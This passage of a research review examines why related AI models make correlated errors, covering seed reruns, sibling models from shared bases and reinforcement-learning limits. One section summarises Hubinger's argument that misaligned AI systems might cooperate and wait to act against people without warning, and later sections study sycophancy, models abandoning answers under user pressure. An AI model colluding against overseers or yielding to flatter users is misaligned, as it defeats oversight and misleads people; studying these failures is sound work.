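Siblings fit the model less well than reruns, because they all start with any gaps in their base model's knowledge. One solution is to treat post-training of that base as the development process, so that θ includes the base's gaps. Salako has generalised both models to cases where one version's development depends on another's. Exact copies are the extreme case, and if they always give the same answer to the same input, their joint failure rate equals their individual failure rate, 0.059 in the example.

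The two systems can do different jobs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the covariance formula to a model that writes software and another that checks it. One difficulty function is the chance that the writer makes a given kind of mistake, and the other is the chance that the checker misses it. Ghanem expects a shared lineage to increase the covariance, because a model that tends to produce a mistake also tends to judge it correct. To test this, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the writer's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source. Ghanem treats the broader claim, that related models fail together when they write, defend and attack software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

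### The component-sharing hypothesis

According to the component-sharing hypothesis, systems that share training data, a base model or other components tend to produce the same outcomes, including the same failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* links the idea to 2022 work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which was partly about people whom every employer rejects because the employers rely on similar systems. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, shared components make two systems' difficulty functions more alike. Questions about a fact missing from the shared data are hard for both systems, and a falsehood the base model has learned can pass to every model built on it.

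An important objection is that failures in the Eckhardt–Lee model are correlated even when systems share no components. Overlap in failures between related systems is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if it exceeds the overlap between equally accurate unrelated systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that accurate models make similar errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures, so the components that outsiders can identify do not fully explain the overlap.

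A defender of the hypothesis could reply that such models still share much of their training data. Ghanem makes the related point that changing vendors usually leaves a large overlap in the data. But if any similarity can count as the effect of some undisclosed component, no result could refute the hypothesis. To make it testable, its defenders have to name a component and predict that errors will overlap less when developers replace that component while keeping accuracy the same.

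Sharing a component may also have little effect. Post-training could fill a gap in the base model's abilities for one system but not for another built on the same base. How much of a base model's pattern of errors survives post-training has to be measured.

### The convergence hypothesis

The rival idea is that capable models become similar whatever their origin. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made this claim about representations, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts its inputs. They argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching a "shared statistical model of reality".

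The main test uses pictures with captions. A vision model converts the pictures into representations, and a language model converts the captions. For each captioned picture, the researchers list the other items with the closest representations in each model, then measure how much the two lists overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

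Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for difference. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency that may grow stronger with size. Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world, certain learners end up with the same similarities between items whether they see pictures or text. The proof assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. They acknowledge that real observations do not, since no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

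Huh and colleagues raise other difficulties with the idea that models converge on similar representations. Specialised systems may have little reason to converge, and robotics had not shown the same trend. Researchers also tend to aim for human-like abilities and use similar hardware, so models might converge because their makers make similar choices. The overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

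*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim by showing that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers, which produce longer lists of numbers, inflate certain scores. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers is higher by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption. After they corrected for the effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Chance overlap on the nearest-neighbour measure is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers in their test, so 0.16 is small but well above chance.

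Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links two models shared. This overlap also generally rose with capability, but the trend flattened as they required the links' lengths to match more closely. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), what the models are converging on is also unsettled.

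Two models that represent concepts similarly could still make different errors, because the later steps that turn a representation into an answer may differ. If models did converge on an accurate representation of reality, they would make fewer errors, and Huh and colleagues accordingly expect false statements to decline with scale. Predicting that models will share the remaining errors requires a further assumption, such as that every capable model is misled by the same data or fails on the same unusually hard problems.

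### Observations that would separate the two

The hypotheses make different predictions about how error overlap changes with capability.

| Comparison | Component sharing predicts | Convergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models as both become more capable | Little change, unless they come to share more components | More overlap |
| Relatives and unrelated models of equal accuracy | More overlap among relatives at every level | A difference that shrinks as capability rises |
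| Capable models before and after one replaces a shared component, with accuracy unchanged | Less overlap afterwards | Little change |

The most informative experiment would train models of several capability levels from separate bases, on data with no common sources, and compare them with equally accurate models that share a base. Released models provide weaker evidence because the most capable ones may also share more web data or have been trained on each other's outputs. Both hypotheses could be partly right, with shared components mattering most among weaker models.

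Rising error correlation is not enough to show convergence either. If the systems in the first example stopped failing on easy inputs but remained just as likely to fail on hard ones, their error correlation would rise from 0.39 to 0.47, even though their joint failure rate and the set of inputs that are hard for them would hardly change. Researchers therefore need to compare performance on individual questions, or at least on questions of similar difficulty.

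### Hubinger's homogeneity argument

Both hypotheses leave open how many separate lineages there will be. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would come from only a few. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so its owner would deploy many copies or fine-tunes instead of training a new system for each use. Most other organisations would buy access. Those that trained their own would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed run would be expensive. Developers would also use their first advanced system to help build its successors.

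Hubinger's main concern was alignment, or whether systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He expected advanced systems to be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree, which would make aligning the first one critical. He also thought that similar systems would cooperate easily, so misaligned ones might all wait for the best moment to act against people, giving no early warning.

One critic replied that anyone calling systems homogeneous should specify in what respect. Developers might use the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and alignment could depend heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that a system's descendants would share the training that made it generally capable, and that later fine-tuning would mostly direct them to particular tasks. Another reply was that developers would try many approaches as long as nobody knew how to align such systems.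 Critics also doubted that similarity would ensure cooperation, since people are built alike and still fail to reach agreements.

The economic part of the argument is stronger than the inference about behaviour. High training costs encourage developers to build on existing models, as the many descendants of models like Granite 3.1 show. But the number of lineages does not determine how similar the models within each one will be. Fine-tunes of the same model could differ in alignment while sharing many gaps in knowledge, or be similarly aligned but have different gaps.

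## Experiments that repeat or vary a training run

Released models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which shared step of a lineage makes two systems alike. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one thing at a time. If two runs differ only in the random seed, any difference between the finished models is due to chance. A new architecture or dataset that changes results no more than a new seed does may therefore have had no effect. But training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

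### Ten runs of one recipe

PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), and 45 of the 50 are new. Every run updated its weights 143,000 times, using an English text collection of 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Average accuracy on each test was similar from seed to seed. But on four of the eight tests, models of every size did no better than random guessing, so only the other four can show whether the runs learned equally well.

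Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare each run's choices with those of the original run of the same size. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on the two tests they highlight. On a four-option test where models pick each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75). Unlike error consistency, this kappa does not adjust for accuracy, so agreement on difficult questions may be even lower.

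Agreement was about 0.7 after 1,000 updates and had fallen to 0.5 by 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin with the same wrong default answers. If so, the runs agreed early on because they had not yet learned much, and their answers diverged as they learned.

Two of the fifty runs failed, both among the ten at the largest size, so PolyPythias gives no reason to assume that bigger models are more stable. The final accuracy of both runs was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, or sudden jumps in training error. Statistics of their weights set them apart well before their test scores fell, but predicted the final scores reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 updates.

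### Steady scores and changing answers

Two runs can answer many questions differently and still get similar scores, because each may be right about equally often where they differ. Suppose two equally able runs are tested on n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the questions. If each run is equally likely to be the one that is right, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With 1,000 questions and d = 0.2, this is 1.4 percentage points, so the scores will usually be within 3 points of each other even though the runs differ on 200 questions.

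Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured both scores and answers, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each task. The table shows five of the tasks, each with two possible answers.

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Same answer in two runs | Share of one run's errors that another repeats |
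|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 94.8% | 83% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 94.5% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 71% |
| WiC (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% | 67% |
| MultiRC (whether a proposed answer is correct) | 79.0% | 12.2 | 76.2% | 43% |
| COPA (which of two events is the likelier cause or effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% | 40% |

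The last column follows from the others. Runs that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so:

share both wrong = (agreement + 1 − 2 × accuracy) / 2

On BoolQ, two runs both get (0.948 + 1 − 1.701) / 2 = 12.3% of questions wrong, which is 83% of the 15% that an average run gets wrong. If errors were independent, a second run would repeat only 15% of the first run's errors. These runs share most of their weaknesses, though about one error in six disappears with a new seed. On WiC, two runs typically disagreed on a fifth of the questions, even though scores varied by only a few points.

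On MultiRC and COPA, even the scores were unstable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small training sets are one cause of such instability, but the correlation between training set size and variation in scores across their tasks was only −0.25, and MultiRC has a fairly large training set. All the runs on a task started from the same pretrained weights, so the differences between them in the table come only from chance in fine-tuning.

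The paper opens with a diagram of an invented example, in which two models each score 60% but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. This is the lowest agreement possible, since two models that are each right on 60% of questions must both be right on at least 20%. Some of the measured figures are faulty. As evidence that answers can change between runs even when scores stay steady, Zhou and colleagues cite a task called MRPC, with an average accuracy of 90.3% but only 52.3% of questions right in both runs. Two runs with that average must both be right on at least 80.7% of questions. Their figures for another task, CB, are impossible for the same reason. The figures for the five tasks in the table do not have this problem.

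### Runs with billions of weights

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used repeated runs to find out which differences between architectures were real. Eight models of one design, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on most similar tests. On two tests that require a model to write out facts from a document, they differed by up to 8 and 9 points. The differences were much the same when every run received the data in the same order, so different starting weights are enough to cause them.

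Some of this variation may not reflect differences in skill. If each pair of runs differed on 20% of questions, as in the earlier example, eight equally able runs would typically span about 2.8 points on a test of 1,000 questions, but only 1.3 points on LAMBADA, which has about 5,000 passages. A 4-point range on LAMBADA therefore suggests that some runs really were better at the task.

The largest models in the repeated pretraining runs covered here have 3 billion weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with three seeds on 21 billion tokens. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks, and their scores on any one benchmark differed by at most 2.0 points.

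Narrower skills moved further. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, two of the twelve groups of questions varied much more than the rest:

| BLiMP questions | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers, such as "at least" | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
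| All twelve groups | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |

The gap between the two skills is 19 points with the first seed and 6 with the second, so reruns at nearly the same level can have different skill profiles. These figures may exaggerate any lasting difference between the runs, because each is an average over six snapshots from the second half of training, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that results on these kinds of question also swing from one snapshot to the next within a run.

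One such run took about 1,136 GPU-hours, or three days on 16 chips, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not repeat most of their other experiments because of the cost. An earlier project trained ten models of 7 billion weights with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that its snapshots are not public. Developers do not publish repeated runs of frontier models, so outsiders cannot tell whether variation among models with 3 billion weights is a good guide to variation among frontier models.

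### Abilities that only some runs learn

An average and a standard deviation describe a group of runs well if most of them score near the middle. They can mislead when each run either learns an ability or fails to. Suppose a run scores 90% on some task if it has learned the necessary method and 20% if it has not, and larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Share of runs that learn the method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
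|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 41% | 55% | 69% | 83% |

The average score rises smoothly with model size, although no run scores between 20% and 90%. At the size where half the runs succeed, two reruns of the same recipe have a 50% chance of differing by 70 points. A few seeds may not reveal this variation. If 30% of runs learn the method, three runs have a 34% chance (0.7³) of all failing, in which case the researcher would conclude that models of that size lack the ability.

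Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report results from a much larger model that may form two clusters. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The overall scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and their average, 73.8, is not close to any of them. The run that scored 68.7 overall scored 35.6 on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others.

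The low run probably did not simply fail to learn logic. It left out the requested final answer 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute large swings in scores on them to a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now tended to answer "unknown". Its results on false and unknown statements did not change.

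Three runs are also too few to establish two clusters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation across runs of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that detecting even their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training. Other behaviour varied much less. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long.

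Allen-Zhu suggests how an ability could depend on the seed. If the training data contain one-step and three-step problems but none with two steps, a model has no gradual path to the three-step problems. It may learn them suddenly after long training, at a point that is hard to predict. This could not be tested with the 1.3-billion-weight models because they did little better than guess even on two-step problems, so there were no successes to compare with the failures.

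### Changing the method by degrees

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares the effect of changing an image classifier's seed with the effects of larger changes. Earlier work had found that accurate classifiers made similar mistakes, but developers had trained nearly all of them in similar ways. The study therefore compared ResNet-50, a standard network, with models that differed from it by increasing degrees. The main comparison included only models that scored between 74% and 78% on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, so differences in accuracy could have little effect.

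They measured how often exactly one of the two models was right. The last column below is calculated from those results and the models' accuracies, using the error consistency formula.

| Main difference from the base model | Models | Exactly one right | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Over 20 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 |
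| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 |

If two models' errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 36% of images. The most different pair fell far short of that, but its errors overlapped much less than those of two reruns. The extra variety was useful when models were combined. ResNet-50 and a rerun of itself together reached 77.3% accuracy, while ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the most different model, reached 83.4%.

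The table cannot isolate the effect of each change, because a model with a new dataset often had a new architecture and objective too. The individual results suggest that combining changes mattered most. A model trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with the usual category labels, differed from ResNet-50 on only 12.5% of images. SimCLR, which used a different objective on the original ImageNet images, differed on 12.8%. The three models that differed most, at 16.9% to 23.0%, were trained to match web images with their captions. Two of those three were not trained on ImageNet's labels, which may be another reason for their unusual errors.

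Changing the dataset and changing the architecture also had different effects on which categories a model recognised well. CLIP-S, one of the models trained on captions, was better than ResNet-50 at recognising human-made objects and worse at recognising nature. A network with a different architecture disagreed with ResNet-50 on more images than a rerun of ResNet-50 did, but the disagreements followed no clear pattern by category.

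Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, likewise found that how a network learned depended more on its architecture than on its starting weights or optimisation method, which had little effect. They trained small image classifiers in 2,296 configurations and recorded each one's predictions about 70 times during training. The predictions followed similar paths from random guessing towards the correct labels, and three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the differences between models. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

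That result concerns images the networks had trained on, where most reached almost perfect accuracy. On new images, the median error rate ranged from 9.6% for one architecture to 39.7% for another, so similar paths through training do not imply similar mistakes afterwards.

Two of the language-model studies also vary the method, but they report only scores, not which questions each model missed. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-weight design on different mixtures of text. One mixture, C4, was entirely web text, while another, from the SmolLM3 project, combined more heavily filtered web text with code and mathematics. The C4 model scored higher on PIQA, a test of practical common sense (71.3 to 68.7), and the SmolLM3 model scored higher on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (61.9 to 41.4). In the three-seed experiment, which used a third mixture, the largest differences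 between seeds were 0.3 points on PIQA and 0.8 on ARC-Easy. Each of the other mixtures had only one run, but the 20-point gap on ARC-Easy is far too large to be due to the seed, so training data can evidently change a language model's profile even when the architecture stays the same.

Allen-Zhu kept the data the same and changed the architecture. On artificial tasks that each tested one skill, linear models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, stored about 40% more facts per weight than transformers, but transformers could follow two to four times as many reasoning steps as linear models could. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on ordinary text, most differences between the architectures were too small to distinguish from the effect of changing the random seed. The clearest exception was that linear models were worse at retrieving facts from a passage.

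## Experiments on models descended from one base

Researchers have studied how much of a base model remains after post-training by fine-tuning one base in several ways and by tracking real models through published snapshots from pretraining to release. The results of two of the most detailed studies seem to conflict. In one, models resembled others built on the same base, but in the other, models that shared a base gave in to user pressure on different questions.

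### Why siblings stay close together

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained image networks to read chest X-rays and to recognise objects in photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Some networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. Two networks fine-tuned from the pretrained weights made similar mistakes, while two trained from random weights made different ones.

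The weights suggest why. Many different sets of weights can give a network a low loss, or training error. Neyshabur and colleagues took two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and tested blends of them:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ between 0 and 1

If two networks lie in the same low-loss region, networks made by blending their weights should also perform well. Blends of two fine-tuned networks did, but blends of two networks trained from scratch performed much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. Sharing starting weights therefore kept two networks in the same region only when those weights were pretrained.

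The fine-tuned networks also processed images in similar ways, especially in their early layers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two networks fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82 in one early layer and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from scratch scored 0.01 and 0.04 in the same layers. The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, and accurate networks disagree less. Neyshabur and colleagues did not correct for this when they counted shared and unshared mistakes, which is a weakness of the study.

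To study when training paths separate, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Very early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different low-loss regions. The same change made later had no such effect, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. Models descended from one base therefore usually begin separate training after the period when small differences have the most effect.

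However, Kwok and colleagues found that larger changes could separate stable networks and that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. They also cite work from 2023 in which chance variation in fine-tuning led language models to different regions. The image results therefore give reason to expect sibling models to be alike, but researchers have to measure how alike language models remain after long post-training.

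### Inherited tokenizers

Some properties pass to descendants unchanged. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, because a new tokenizer would require the model to relearn its input layer. Câmara counted the tokens that seven tokenizers produce from the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table gives some of the counts relative to English, so 2 means twice as many tokens as the English text.

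| Language | Pythia (2023) | Qwen 2.5 (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | OpenAI's o200k (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 10.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Tamil | 9.7 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Yorùbá | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 3.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. Any model fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5 will therefore be relatively cheap to use in Vietnamese and expensive in Tamil, unless its developer replaces the tokenizer. Models descended from the same base share these disadvantages in particular languages, but the languages affected differ between bases.

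Token counts do not measure how well a model understands a language, and these counts come from a single legal text. Câmara argues that descendants also inherit most of their base's knowledge, because fine-tuning adds new facts slowly and makes models more likely to invent facts. This argument relies on earlier research, and Câmara's own comparison covers only tokenizers.

### Swapping the instruction data

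*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from its base model or from its fine-tuning. Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

The experiment began with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Their developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The fine-tuned models sometimes had opposite biases. On the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17. If the instruction data caused the difference, swapping the datasets should reverse it.

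Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure such as 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers with and without the misleading element, scaled between −1 and 1.

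Changing only the random seed caused noticeable variation, with some biases near zero under one seed and much larger under another. Even bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the points was tightest. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group:

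silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap completely.

| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that looks for natural groups | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

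Grouping models by base worked better than grouping them by instruction data, and at least as well as the groups the algorithm found. On the certainty effect and one other bias, most models also kept the direction typical of their base after the swap. But all the silhouette scores are low, and two models with the same base differed almost as much as two with different bases. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases, a difference of about 11%. Models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer together than models with different data.

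The experiment cannot show which difference between the bases mattered, since OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models only lightly, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This could preserve more of the base's influence than full fine-tuning would. They partly addressed this objection by testing fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B made by others, which again grouped by base.

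### Which questions siblings give in on

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. It covers 741 checkpoints, or saved snapshots, from 30 lineages, including several cases where developers trained different models from one base.

Each test begins with a short moral story, such as someone baking peanut cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. Huang and Cai insert a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The simulated user then disagrees, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. The effect of pressure is how much more likely the model is to abandon the verdict under either kind of pressure than after the neutral remark. The average effect over 240 stories is the model's amount of yielding, and the list of effects for each story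 is its item map.

To see where a finished model's map comes from, Huang and Cai tried to predict it from an earlier checkpoint or a sibling. Two models might look alike just because the same verdicts are easy to dislodge without any pressure. They therefore made one prediction from the source model's answers without pressure, and another that added its item map. They tested both on stories they had not used to fit the predictions:

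share of remaining error removed = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

For Tülu-3 8B, a model built on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, adding the map removes 85% of the squared error left by the unpressured answers when the source is the model's own checkpoint after preference training. When the source is a sibling built on the same Llama base, the map removes 19%. The table uses a broader version of this measure that covers all 13 kinds of pressure.

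| Finished model | Predicted from its base | From its best sibling | From its own preference-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | 1% | 7% | 78% |
| Tülu-3 70B | −1% | 29% | 97% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 9% | 10% | 92% |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 8% | 23% | 91% |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero-Math | 94% | 91% | – |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero-IF | 33% | 70% | – |

A negative figure means adding the map made the prediction slightly worse. The last two models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with no preference-training stage.

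Two models descended from Llama-3.1 8B responded differently when the user disagreed with their verdict on the peanut story. The chance of abandoning the verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

The high figures in the last column are not very surprising, because only a final round of reinforcement learning separates Tülu-3 and the OLMo-3 models from their preference-training checkpoints, and it changed the maps little. The low figures for siblings are more informative, but they understate the overall resemblance because the measure excludes everything that can be predicted from the answers models gave without pressure. Within a typical model, those answers accounted for 71% of the variation in how much one common form of disagreement moved its moral verdicts.

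In a practical test that left the unpressured answers in, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. Testing its preference-training checkpoint identified 90% of these stories, and testing a sibling model identified 50%, compared with 20% for a random list. An auditor who had tested only the sibling would therefore miss half of the worst cases.

### Whether the two results conflict

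The two studies are compatible, mainly because they make different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues compared models that share a base with models that do not, while Huang and Cai mainly compared close relatives with distant ones. If a sibling model's map removes 19% of the remaining error and an unrelated model's map would remove 5%, siblings are more alike than unrelated models but still predict each other poorly.

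The level of detail in the measurements explains some of the difference. When Itzhak and colleagues scored each scenario separately, the advantage of grouping by base over grouping by instruction data fell from 0.076 to 0.032. Huang and Cai likewise found that averages changed less than individual answers. Between the base and the finished model, the rate of yielding typically rose or fell by 11 percentage points, while the pattern of yielding across items changed almost entirely. But grouping by base still worked best with the scenario scores, so the level of detail cannot explain all of the difference.

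The amount of post-training probably matters too. Itzhak and colleagues gave each model one round of fine-tuning on about 350,000 examples, while Tülu-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Huang and Cai's data include a partial test, because five OLMo-3 models were post-trained only with reinforcement learning. For these models, the base removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error, and the best sibling removed 67% to 91%. Lightly trained siblings can therefore resemble each other closely even on individual questions.

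This test does not separate the effects of the amount and type of training. The result also depends on the conversation format. When the conversations used the models' own chat format instead of plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the base's figures for the same five models fell to between 5% and 76%.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether base models yield to pressure at all. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave five base models and their instruction-tuned versions questions with misleading cues, such as a user's wrong guess. They counted how many times a model that was right without the cue switched to the suggested answer. The Llama-3.1-8B base did so 11 times and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five families, the base switched less than 4% as often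 as its instruction-tuned version. Huang and Cai, by contrast, found that most of their lineages already yielded before post-training. The two studies used different methods. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation, and most of their cues did not challenge an earlier answer.

The exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose base switched 5,580 times, more than its instruction-tuned version. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter their pretraining data and write some of it. If so, a base can acquire behaviors from the post-training of earlier models, and the effects of pretraining and post-training are harder to separate than assumed in these experiments.

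### Sharing a foundation model

Unlike the studies of cognitive biases and sycophancy, which measured tendencies, *Picking on the Same Person* measured whether sibling models fail at tasks together. This 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced the component-sharing hypothesis. They divided the rate at which every system in a group fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. The ratio was reliably higher for systems that shared training data.

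Results were mixed for systems adapted from one foundation model, a base meant for many tasks. In both image and language tasks, the ratio depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. As in the evidence on sycophancy, a shared base did not determine how much its descendants' failures overlapped.

The ratio is hard to compare between groups with different accuracy. Two systems that each fail 20% of people can both fail at most 20%, five times the 4% expected by chance. If each fails 5%, the ratio can reach 20. Differences in difficulty alone can also raise the ratio above 1.

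### Whether reinforcement learning can exceed the base

If post-training only makes a model more reliable at things its base can already do, models descended from the same base will have the same upper limit on their capabilities. Researchers have debated whether post-training is limited in this way since 2025, mostly for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has an independent probability s of success:

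pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Pass@k at high k therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that training raised the second figure but not the first. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems:

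| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On AIME24, a 30-question mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. By contrast, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, from the R1-Distill series, beat its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can supply methods the base lacks.

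One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every number of attempts. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because programs seldom pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also checked by hand a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved on a school-level mathematics test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

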